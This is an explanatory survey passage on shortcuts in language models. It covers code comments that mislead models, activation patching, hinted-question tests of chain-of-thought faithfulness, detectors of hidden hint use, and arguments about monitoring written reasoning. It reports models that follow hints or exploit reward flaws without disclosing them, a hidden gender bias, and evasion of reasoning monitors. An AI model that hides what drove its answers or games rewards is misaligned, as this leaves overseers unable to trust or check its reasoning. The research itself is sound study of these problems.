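The researchers wrote 45 triplets of short programs. Each triplet has an aligned version, a version with a changed cue (a name or comment) and a version with changed code. In their example, the cue edit changes "even" to "odd", and the code edit changes 0 to 1. The triplet below is reconstructed from those two edits, and the rest of its wording is illustrative.

Aligned:

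```python
def compute(n):
    # Return whether n is even.
    return n % 2 == 0

print(compute(4))
```

Changed cue:

```python
def compute(n):
    # Return whether n is odd.
    return n % 2 == 0

print(compute(4))
```

Changed code:

```python
def compute(n):
    # Return whether n is even.
    return n % 2 == 1

print(compute(4))
```

The expression `n % 2` gives the remainder after division by 2, which is 0 for the number 4. The aligned program therefore prints True, as its comment suggests. The program with the changed cue also prints True, but its comment suggests False. The program with the changed code prints False, but its comment still suggests True.

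The code is identical in the aligned and changed-cue versions, so a model that gets only the aligned one right can't have failed because the code became harder. Harder code could explain a failure on the changed-code version, since `== 1` might be harder to evaluate than `== 0`. The triplets don't include a fourth version with both "odd" and 1, which would be aligned again and would show how hard the new code is by itself.

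### Four-way scoring

The models had two tasks, output prediction and test writing. In test writing, they wrote three assertions about the function, such as `assert compute(4) == True`. An assertion passes if the function returns the stated value.

Abdelsalam and colleagues labelled each answer as consistent with the execution, the cue, both or neither. When a model predicts the output for a conflict item, these labels match the three-way scoring used so far. An execution-consistent answer is correct, a cue-consistent answer is a cue-matching error, and an answer consistent with neither is an other error. Aligned items need the label "both", and so does test writing, because the model picks its own inputs. For example, an assertion that the earlier function `largest` returns 5 for [5, 0] passes under either reading.

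The table shows how many of the 45 outputs each model predicted correctly, calculated from the published percentages.

| | Aligned | Changed cue | Changed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 40 | 20 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 29 | 20 |
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35 | 16 | 15 |

Cue-matching errors made up as much as 49% of the answers to conflict items. Every model got at least 33% right, so where the cue-matching rate was 49%, other errors made up at most 18% of answers, and at least about 73% of the errors matched the cue. This is less striking if many of the programs print True or False, because then the only plausible wrong answer is the one the cue suggests, as on HANS.

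The researchers used McNemar's test to check whether the drops in accuracy could be chance. The test uses only the programs that a model got right one time and wrong the other, to determine whether they changed mostly in one direction. For Llama 3.1 with changed cues, the published figures imply that nine programs went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of all nine going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.004. That was the weakest of the eight results, and all eight remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

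The results were similar when the models wrote tests. For aligned programs, 78% to 90% of their assertions passed, compared with 50% to 71% when the cue was changed and 34% to 53% when the code was changed. On conflict items, 18% to 42% of assertions matched only the cue, 9% to 23% matched neither the cue nor the code, and up to 15% matched both, depending on the model and the type of conflict.

### How the programs were chosen

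None of these rates estimates how often models misread ordinary code, because Abdelsalam and colleagues kept a pair of programs only if at least one of the four models got the aligned version right and gave the cue's answer to the conflicting one. With 45 pairs and four models, this rule guaranteed that at least 45 of the 180 answers to the conflicting programs would be cue-matching errors. Correct answers fell by 66, from 146 on the aligned programs to 80 on the conflicting ones, and the selection rule could account for much of that drop.

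The rule also weakens the significance tests. The probability of 0.004 is valid only if nobody picked the programs by looking at how these models answered them. Choosing the programs with one group of models and testing a different group would have avoided the problem.

Test writing is less exposed to selection bias because the selection used only output prediction, though both tasks used the same programs and models. With changed cues, the average loss was 24 percentage points in test writing and 37 in output prediction. We would expect a gap in this direction if selection had inflated the output-prediction figure, but some of the gap may arise because assertions that match both readings count as passes.

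### Activation patching

A language model divides its input into *tokens*, which are words, numbers, symbols or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At every layer, its internal state is a long list of numbers for each token. Each layer adds to the numbers in these lists, partly by drawing on the lists of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the final token's list determines a score for every possible next token, and the model's answer comes from those scores.

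*Activation patching* copies part of the internal state from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal states, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one state with the saved one, and checks how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". If it moves a long way, the copied state carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Repeating this for other states shows where in the model that information is.

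The same procedure works for "even" and "odd". Every edit in the triplets replaces tokens with an equal number of new ones, so later tokens keep their positions and each state in one run has a counterpart in the other. Abdelsalam and colleagues started at the edit and swapped states one layer and one token at a time, or one group of neighbouring tokens if the edit changed several.

They measured the effect with a recovery score. Let m be the model's score for the answer that goes with the source run, where the copied state comes from, minus its score for the answer that goes with the destination run, where the state is inserted. Then

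recovery = (m after patching − m in destination run) / (m in source run − m in destination run)

A recovery of 0 means that the patch did not change the preference, and 1 means that it moved the preference all the way to its value in the source run. Suppose the "odd" program is the source and the "even" program the destination, so m is the score for False minus the score for True. If m is 3 in the source run, −2 in the destination run and 1 after patching, the recovery is (1 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.6, and the model now prefers False. The researchers counted any place with a recovery of at least 0.3, even if patching there did not change the answer. In this example, a recovery of 0.3 would leave m at −0.5, and the model would still answer True.

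### Layers and tokens

In one program that Qwen2.5 read, the code gave True and the cue implied False. Patching had a strong effect first at the token "odd" in an early layer, then at "0" in later layers, and finally at the prompt's last token in the final layers. The same three stages appeared across all 720 output-prediction runs, which covered four models, 45 triplets, two types of conflict and both directions of copying. Qwen2.5 has 28 layers and the other models have 32.

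| Where the state was copied | Layer with the strongest effect (median) | Recovery (median) |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or number | about 2 | 1.01 |
| Tokens in between | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| Last token of the prompt | 23–26 | 1.00 |

Only a few of the tokens in between had an effect large enough to count. The average was 3.67 per run, but the median was one.

The high recoveries at the two ends are almost guaranteed. Copying the state of the changed word near the start of the model is nearly the same as changing the word, and copying the state of the last token near the end is nearly the same as copying the answer. Much of the effect also passes through a few tokens around a third of the way through the model, and this result could have come out differently.

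The behavioural comparison had already shown that the changed word caused errors, because the word was the only difference between the two prompts and the models ran without randomness. Patching helps show how. By the middle layers, the comment has changed the model's state at a token of the code itself, such as the 0 in the even-number check, so its influence isn't confined to a final choice between two finished answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the state at the 0 contains a distorted reading of the code or only information copied from the comment, which later layers then use.

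It also doesn't explain why the model sometimes follows the comment instead of the code. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching finds only the parts of a model that deal with the difference between the two prompts. When only the comment changes, patching can easily miss the parts that work out what the code does, because the code is the same in both runs. The three stages also aren't a distinctive sign of shortcut use, because the medians combine changed comments with changed code, and the runs include programs on which the model was not misled.

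*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that the choice of method can change the conclusions. Abdelsalam and colleagues checked some of their own choices by using cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5 and by copying in both directions, and the pattern was similar each time. Copying from the aligned run shows whether a state is enough to restore the right answer, while copying into the aligned run shows whether the model needs that state to keep it.

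For test writing, the researchers cut off each assertion just before the expected value, for example after `assert compute(4) ==`, and measured which value the model preferred. The stages were much the same, except that after the program's tokens (layers 8–10), the effect also appeared at tokens the model had already written in the assertion (layers 11–13). The conflict had therefore reached the unfinished test before the model wrote the expected value.

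### When the comment is right

The programmer's intention matters in test writing, unlike in output prediction, because people write tests partly to catch code that doesn't do what it should. Suppose the programmer meant to detect even numbers but typed 1 instead of 0. The assertion `compute(4) == True` is then correct, and it exposes the bug by failing on the faulty code. Four-way scoring still counts it as a failure that followed the cue.

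Abdelsalam and colleagues acknowledge that neither source is authoritative without outside evidence and that the test-writing task has no independent specification, but they still describe tests that follow the cue as encoding the wrong behaviour. The 18% to 42% of assertions that matched only the cue are better understood as showing which source the models followed. Whether following the cue was a mistake depends on what the programmer intended.

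In real software, either the comment or the code can be wrong. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2007), in *iComment*, searched four large projects, including Linux and Mozilla, and found 60 places where the two disagreed. They judged 33 to be bugs in the code and 27 to be bad comments, and developers had confirmed 12 of the bugs and 7 of the bad comments. According to one Linux comment, code had to hold a lock before calling a certain function, to stop two parts of the program from interfering with each other. One caller didn't, and the developers fixed the code. Mozilla had a very similar comment and violation, but there a developer replied that the comment should have been removed. A reader could not have told from the two comments alone which one was wrong.

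Sometimes the correction is as small as the edits in the triplets. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) describes a function in a widely used Java library that was documented as case-insensitive but was case-sensitive. The developers fixed the mismatch by changing one word of the documentation.

Always trusting the code has drawbacks too. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) found that the expected results models write into tests mostly capture what a program does rather than what its programmers intended. The models did up to 15% better when the tests had names written by developers rather than generated automatically, so names that mislead a model in one task can help it recover the programmer's intention in another.

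Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects and generated tests from the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so they would hinder anyone who later fixed the fault. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. The procedure made this result more likely, because the model revised each test until the test passed on the faulty code or the attempts ran out. Four-way scoring would still count the tests that pass only on the faulty code as successes, because they agree with the execution.

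A tester can avoid the ambiguity by telling the model which source takes precedence. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI running GPT-6 Sol. In each of 40 projects, an instruction file asked for one set of coding conventions and the existing code used another. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway, so it had not misread the code. Agents also have more reason to follow an instruction file than a comment, since the file tells them what to do. When Xu and Wu added a sentence saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation, 91.4% of the choices followed the code.

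## Hinted questions and whether written reasoning is faithful

Activation patching requires full access to a model, which outsiders often lack. They can more often read the text a model writes before its answer, called its *chain of thought*. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. If it were always faithful, testers could find shortcuts just by reading it. Testers commonly check faithfulness by giving a model a hint and seeing whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

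The tester asks a multiple-choice question without a hint, records the answer, and then asks it again with a hint towards another option, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the tester checks whether its written reasoning mentions the professor's opinion. If it does, the model has disclosed the hint. If the reasoning supports C from the subject matter alone, it leaves out something that apparently changed the answer. When C is wrong, the hinted question is a conflict item with C as the lure, and the version without the hint is the neutral item.

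### The first experiments

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that they added biasing features, such as a positional pattern in the answers to solved examples, to prompts for difficult reasoning tasks. The features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

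Turpin and colleagues also found that social stereotypes sometimes influenced answers without being mentioned in the explanations. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from a 2025 study by Matton and colleagues. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders but kept the ages and skills the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and skills but never gender. Any one explanation might seem reasonable, and the omission shows up only when the two versions are compared.

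Chen, Benton and colleagues brought the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six types of hint to academic multiple-choice questions:

- an opinion about the answer
- a claim that the model had chosen that answer before
- a visual pattern marking the answer
- an answer key in the question's metadata
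- grading code that gave the answer away
- an answer supposedly obtained without permission

Young reports their main results. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning somewhat more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off. When training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

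### Switches that happen by chance

Some answers change to the hinted option for no reason connected with the hint, and reasoning that doesn't mention the hint is then perfectly accurate. Chen and colleagues corrected for this. As Luo and colleagues restate the correction, the score is

corrected score = m/α, capped at 1

where m is the share of switches to the hint whose reasoning mentions it, and α allows for switches that happened by chance.

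If α is the share of switches that chance does not explain, the even-spread formula for shortcut errors can be adapted to estimate it. Write S for the number of answers that switch to the hint and O for the number that change to some other option. With k options, chance accounts for about O/(k − 2) of the switches to the hint, so

α = 1 − O/((k − 2)S)

Suppose a tester adds hints to 1,000 four-option questions, and 200 answers switch to the hinted option while 40 switch to one of the two other options. Chance probably produced about 40/2 = 20 of the 200 switches, so the estimated fraction caused by the hint is α = 1 − 20/200 = 0.9. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 45 of the 200 cases, the raw score is 45/200 = 22.5%, and the corrected score is 22.5%/0.9 = 25%. The corrected score equals the 45 mentions divided by the 180 switches that the hint presumably caused.

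The correction matters more for weak hints. If only 50 answers switch to the hint while 60 change to other options, chance explains about 30 of the 50, and α is 0.4. If ten of the 50 mention the hint, the raw score is 20% but the corrected score is 50%.

Dividing by α assumes that the reasoning never mentions the hint after a chance switch. If it sometimes does, the corrected score is too high and could exceed 1, which is why it is capped. The assumed even spread is also doubtful, because Redwood Research found that second attempts at a question tend to drift towards the right answer. When the hint and the first answer are both wrong, that drift adds to O, which makes α too small and the reasoning look more faithful than it is. When the hint is right, the drift adds to S and the error goes the other way.

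*CRoS*, an October 2026 study of a training method, uses open-ended questions, on which a model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by luck. It counts only questions that the model first answered correctly and then got wrong in the way the hint suggested. This gives cleaner cases, but any such selection changes which responses the score describes. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, found that scoring only correct answers on a different kind of test raised one model's measured faithfulness by 7.4 points.

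### What counts as mentioning a hint

Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with versions of the same six types of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer. The table covers the five types that add text to the question. "Relies on it" is the share of switches in which a Claude Sonnet 4 judge classified the reasoning as dependent on the hint. "Combined method" is the share of switches that passed a search for telltale phrases or, failing that, a vote by three other models.

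| The hint says that | Switches | Relies on it | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The metadata lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

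The two methods give very different results when the hint is a professor's opinion. A model may write that a professor favours C and then argue for C entirely on its merits. The phrase search counts this as disclosure, while the stricter judge may not. The choice of method also changes the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the combined method, with 98.9%, and seventh by the judge's verdicts, with 68.3%.

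Young did not correct for chance, which may exaggerate the differences between hints. The sixth hint only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and 186 of 5,976 answers switched to it. If about that many would switch to any given option by chance, α is 1 − 186/650 = 0.71 for the claim about an earlier answer, and the correction raises its score from 35.5% to 50%. The score for the stolen answer key rises less, from 79.4% to 84%, so the gap between the two hints would shrink from 44 points to about 35. This estimate is crude because reordering the options may itself affect the answers.

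DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% for faithfulness with Young's judge, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed between the studies. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single percentage unless the hints and the judging are the same across studies.

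How often a tester sees the hint mentioned also depends on which text they read. By a rough keyword count, the models' reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but their final answers did so in 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though a brief final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Under either explanation, a tester who reads only the final answer would often miss that the model had mentioned the hint.

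With a strict judge and the chance correction, Luo and colleagues found low faithfulness scores in newer small models when the hint was a casual remark by the user, 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12.0% for Gemma-4-12B. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion lowered these to 1.9% and 0%. The reasoning may not have become less faithful overall, because the score covers only answers that still switch, and a model told to ignore a hint is unlikely to cite it as a reason. The instruction improved another measure, the correlation between how strongly each part of the prompt affected the answer and how often the explanation credited it, which rose from 0.27 to 0.48 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.57 for Gemma.

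Luo and colleagues' own remedy is to change the question rather than the explanation. A second model deletes any part of the question that the first explanation did not cite as a reason for the answer, and the original model answers again. This removes any hint that the original model followed without mentioning it, so the hint can no longer influence the answer.

Reasoning can also agree with an answer without disclosing where the answer came from. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that take images and text against users who pressed for wrong answers. The models gave in to the user at similar rates in their reasoning and in their answers, with an average difference of 1.39 percentage points after one message and 0.77 after several. The paper counts this agreement as faithfulness. But reasoning that argues for the user's wrong answer without mentioning the user also agrees with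 the answer, and a hinted-question test would count it as unfaithful.

### Why a wrong answer need not be unfaithful

Suppose a model has to work out the cost of six tickets at £17 each plus a £10 booking fee. It writes that 6 × 17 is 92, adds 10 and answers £102. The right answer is £112. This is a plain error with faithful reasoning, because the written mistake produced the wrong answer and a reader can see what went wrong.

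Now suppose the question came with a hint that the answer was £102, and the model wrote the same lines to justify it. The text and answer would be the same as in the first case, but the reasoning would be unfaithful. To tell the two cases apart, the tester needs to know what the model would have answered without the hint, or whether the answer depends on the written steps.

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of response in tests of models that score other models' answers.

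| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reached without the hint | Faithful-true | Faithful-false |
| Reached by following the hint | Shortcut-true | Shortcut-false |

The honest mistake about the tickets is faithful-false, and the copied £102 is shortcut-false. Human labels in an existing benchmark also separate whether an answer is correct from whether its reasoning is faithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes the benchmark's four codes, one for each combination.

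The labels in the table are a little too simple, because a model can follow a hint without hiding it. A model that writes "I can't check this, so I'll trust the professor" has used a shortcut, but its reasoning is faithful. A model can also write steps it didn't use when there is no hint. Zhang and colleagues label responses mainly by whether the answer still passes once the hint is removed, so strictly speaking their detector measures reliance on hints rather than unfaithful text.

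### Detecting an early commitment

The detector, ConfLens, uses the fact that a model that takes its answer from a hint doesn't need to work it out. After each step of the reasoning, the program interrupts the model and makes it start its final answer. It then looks at the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token and computes

confidence = Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all the tokens. The value is highest, at 0, when one token has all the probability. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, it is −0.69, and if one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is −0.06. ConfLens plots this confidence over the course of the reasoning and measures the area under the curve. A model that is sure of its answer from the start has a larger area than one that becomes sure only near the end.

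Zhang and colleagues tested three small models on mathematics and on predicting what programs do. In the first setting, the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured the right answer. In the second, they trained the models on questions that contained an unstated hint to the answer, such as using it as the question's number. In the third, a flawed reward also accepted certain wrong answers, such as any number divisible by 5. The table shows the chance that ConfLens rates a randomly chosen shortcut response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen response without a shortcut; guessing would give 0.5.

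| | Mathematics | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's hint | 0.78–0.83 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Answer hidden in the question | 0.86–0.94 | 0.69–0.77 |
| Flawed reward | 0.90–0.95 | 0.70–0.77 |

The professor's hint, which is closest to the tests by Turpin and Chen, was the hardest to detect. ConfLens did better on models that had learned in training to exploit a flaw.

For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning and look for signs of cheating. They scored both methods with F1, which combines the share of shortcuts a method catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On mathematics, GPT-4o scored 0.59 to 0.66 and ConfLens 0.73 to 0.95. If half the responses were shortcuts, flagging every response would score 0.67, so GPT-4o would have done no better than that. Neither would ConfLens on programs with the professor's hint, where it scored 0.63 to 0.67. An earlier method,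 TRACE, was about as good as ConfLens on mathematics but took roughly 15 times as long because it samples several answers at every step.

A capable model may be confident early without relying on a hint, because the question is easy. Zhang and colleagues chose challenging problems for the mathematics test, so immediate certainty there is more suspicious than it would be in everyday use.

### How a model can learn to skip its own steps

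Hinted questions reveal that reasoning leaves things out, but not how a model comes to write steps that it doesn't use. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied this in tiny models that they trained from scratch on arithmetic. Each training example has a problem, one written step and an answer:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The numbers wrap around at 97, so 18 − 19 = −1 becomes 96. To find out whether a model uses the written step, the researchers replace its first number at random. If 18 becomes 50, a model that uses the step should answer 50 − 19 = 31. A model that doesn't use it works from the original problem and still answers 96.

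The training data also contained deliberate errors. Some examples had a wrong number in the problem, and some had a wrong number in the written step, but the final answer was always correct for the original problem. When few written steps were wrong, the models learned to use them. Once the share of wrong steps passed a threshold, which depended on how many of the problems contained errors, the models increasingly ignored the step and worked from the problem. They still wrote a step, because every training example had one.

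Just below the threshold, the models kept using the step even though skipping it would have predicted the answers slightly better. The researchers attribute this to a preference for simple rules, since getting the answer from the step takes one operation and getting it from the problem takes two. When they made the problems longer, so that skipping the step took more work, the models relied on the step more. At moderate error rates, a model first learned to use the step and later learned to skip it, with a period of greater uncertainty in between.

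The study also uses a second definition, under which reasoning is faithful only if the step and the answer are both correct. This definition would count the honest mistake about the tickets as unfaithful. Replacing a number in the step avoids this problem, because it shows whether the answer depends on the step, whether or not the step is correct. The experiment shows that unfaithful reasoning can arise without hints or rewards, from ordinary training on text with unreliable written steps, but the models are too small to show that large ones learn in the same way.

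### Known cases for testing the measures

Researchers have proposed many measures of faithfulness, but it's hard to tell which ones work. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that no measure is definitive unless the model's underlying reasoning is known. In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (2026), Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva built a benchmark called Bona Fide to supply cases where it is known. According to Pan and Pan, the cases come from responses that either answer correctly outright or follow a wrong hint.

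If a model gives the exact wrong answer that a prompt hinted at, and would almost never give that answer without the hint, the hint is very probably the cause. If the model's written reasoning nevertheless presents the answer as the result of independent work, the tester has an example of unfaithful reasoning without looking inside the model. This inference, like the one made by counting errors that match the lure, is weaker when the hinted answer is also a common mistake, because some of the cases attributed to the hint will then be plain errors.

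Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, used Bona Fide to compare several methods by balanced accuracy, the average of a method's accuracy on faithful responses and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. A method that called every response unfaithful would score 0.50, regardless of how many were unfaithful. The table shows results for a Qwen3 model.

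| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Calling everything unfaithful | 0.50 |
| Cutting the reasoning short to see if the answer changes | 0.54 |
| A language model judging the text | 0.58 |
| Info Gain, based on the model's output probabilities | 0.74 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal state at the last token | 0.82 |
| VERITAS, their own method | 0.85 |

VERITAS translates the model's internal states into the words they make it more likely to write, then tracks how those words change from layer to layer and over the course of the reasoning. A simple classifier learns which patterns go with unfaithful responses.

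Two of the most familiar methods, cutting the reasoning short and asking another model to judge it, did little better than calling everything unfaithful. The two best methods had the advantage of learning from labelled examples. They may have learned to recognise when a model is following a hint, which is not quite the same as recognising unfaithful reasoning. Results on another benchmark, which has human labels and four different sets of questions, are consistent with this. The classifier that had scored 0.82 scored between 0.52 and 0.73 on that benchmark. VERITAS also did worse, scoring 0.77 and 0.72 on two of the sets, and a version without one of its features scored 0.60 on a set of hard biology questions.

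### What silence about a hint shows

The argument from hints to unfaithful reasoning has two premises. First, comparing the runs with and without the hint shows that the hint changed the answer, apart from a share of chance switches that can be estimated. Second, the written reasoning supports the answer with reasons that don't include the hint. If both are true, the reasoning omits a cause of the answer. The dispute is about how much this omission matters.

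*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues against treating written reasoning as an explanation of how a model works. It estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that use chains of thought treat them this way, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. If a model helps choose a treatment and its written reasoning omits the factor that determined the choice, a doctor who checks the reasoning may approve a choice based on something irrelevant.

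Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the reasoning may simply be incomplete. A model computes far more than a few paragraphs can report, so any account of its computation leaves things out. They first repeated the usual test on three small models and found that the reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80% of switches. They then examined those cases in three other ways.

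The first test replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, it depended at least partly on the reasoning. In many settings this happened in more than 20% of the silent cases, and in one setting in 60%. In most settings, however, the answer usually stayed the same, so the model often didn't need the written reasoning to reach it. A second method makes a model unlearn single reasoning steps. For one of the models, it found at least one step that mattered in half or more of the cases.

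Next, they sampled many responses to each hinted question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor's hint, this chance approached 90% at k = 16. The researchers take the rise as a sign that many of the responses that left out the hint were simply incomplete. But a model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its responses would produce nearly the same figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89. They answer that random mentions should also have made the chance rise for the other types of hint, where it stayed nearly flat. But it would also stay nearly flat if the model mentioned those hints at random in almost none of its responses. And a person who relies on written reasoning usually sees only one response, which may not mention the hint even if others would.

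Their third method is more informative. A hint can affect the answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* notes that the 2023 experiments ruled out only the possibility that a question affects the answer solely through the written reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava measured both routes by mixing prompts and reasoning. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer.

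direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

"Hinted reasoning" is what the model wrote when it saw the hint. Suppose p is 0.10 with the original question and reasoning, 0.30 when only the question has the hint, and 0.45 when only the reasoning comes from the hinted run. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on every task, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. With an answer key in the metadata, the direct effect was generally larger.

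This is good evidence that reasoning can affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint, but it doesn't show that the reasoning accurately explains why the model chose that answer. A paragraph that argues for C will make C more likely whatever led the model to write it, and a reader still can't tell that the professor's suggestion prompted the argument.

Zaman and Srivastava also acknowledge that their automatic judge was poor at spotting mentions of the hint. It found 31% of them, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Their conclusions held when they kept only responses that contained none of the hint's words, so the judge's errors probably affect the 80% figure more than their other results.

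"Incomplete" may be a better description than "unfaithful" for written reasoning that includes steps the model used but omits something else that influenced its answer. But the distinction hardly matters to someone checking whether gender affected a hiring decision if the reasoning leaves out gender's influence.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

A model can copy a hint such as "the answer is C" without writing anything down, so its failure to mention the hint may be weak evidence about tasks that it can't do without written reasoning. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, makes this case in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It regards a chain of thought more as a scratchpad for work that needs memory or planning than as a report. For safety monitoring, the scratchpad needs to reveal what the model is doing on demanding tasks, but it doesn't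 need to record every influence.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Models often used simple hints without saying so. When they had to work something out before they could use the hint, they gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint only slightly more often than they gave that answer with no hint. The tiny arithmetic models are consistent with this, since they relied more on the written step when skipping it took more work.

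Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested larger models in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, with results that seem less encouraging at first. They removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. On school mathematics problems, it changed 8.8% of the time for GPT-5.4, 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 87.5% for o4-mini, an older OpenAI model. They call reasoning "decorative" when removing a single sentence rarely changes the answer and the reasoning as a whole doesn't improve accuracy.

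The second condition is essential, as Kimi-K2.5 shows. Removing a sentence from its reasoning changed only 1.4% of its mathematics answers, but its accuracy was 96% with reasoning and 2% without. It clearly needed to write out its reasoning, though it could usually do without any one sentence. A low figure for GPT-5.4 or Claude may likewise mean only that each step is easy to reconstruct from the others. In a separate experiment, three models judged film reviews, some with a single clue to the reviewer's opinion and some with conflicting clues. Removing a sentence changed 3% to 18% of answers for the single-clue reviews and 28% to 35% for the others, so individual steps mattered more when the models had to weigh conflicting clues.

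The reassurance about demanding tasks has two limits. First, which tasks are demanding depends on the model, and a model may be able to do silently a calculation that its predecessor had to write out. Second, some harmful influences are as easy for a model to use as a hint. GPT-3.5 did not need to write out any reasoning to favour the woman for the nursing job, and a monitor designed to catch complicated plans would not have detected this.

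## Correct answers reached by shortcuts

Sorting wrong answers reveals a shortcut only when the shortcut fails. The person who puts every brown envelope on the pile of bills is right about most of them, and the correctly sorted ones look the same as if someone had opened them. To find shortcuts behind right answers, researchers have to examine how the model reached them, by asking for the rule it used, questioning it about intermediate steps or reading its working. In most of these studies researchers don't plant a cue, so "shortcut" is used more loosely here for any method that gets the answer without the reasoning the task is meant to test.

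### The rule behind a grid puzzle

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used 480 puzzles from the ConceptARC collection in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. In one puzzle, the change removes the top and bottom objects. In the main version of the test, models received each grid as a table of digits, with an arbitrary digit for each colour.

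The models had to give both the new grid and the rule in words, and the researchers classified each rule by hand. An *intended* rule expresses the idea the puzzle was designed to test, an *unintended* rule fits the examples in some other way, and an *incorrect* rule does not fit them. For the puzzle above, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the intended rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong result on the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the least frequent digits, which happened to give the right answer.

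The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3, calculated from the published percentages.

| o3's stated rule | Right grid | Wrong grid |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 264 | 11 |
| Unintended | 76 | 61 |
| Incorrect | 23 | 42 |
| Unclear or missing | 0 | 3 |

o3 gave an unintended rule for 137 puzzles and got the right grid in 76 of them. Someone who examined only the wrong grids would have found 61 of these rules and missed the other 76. Overall, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people, who worked from pictures.

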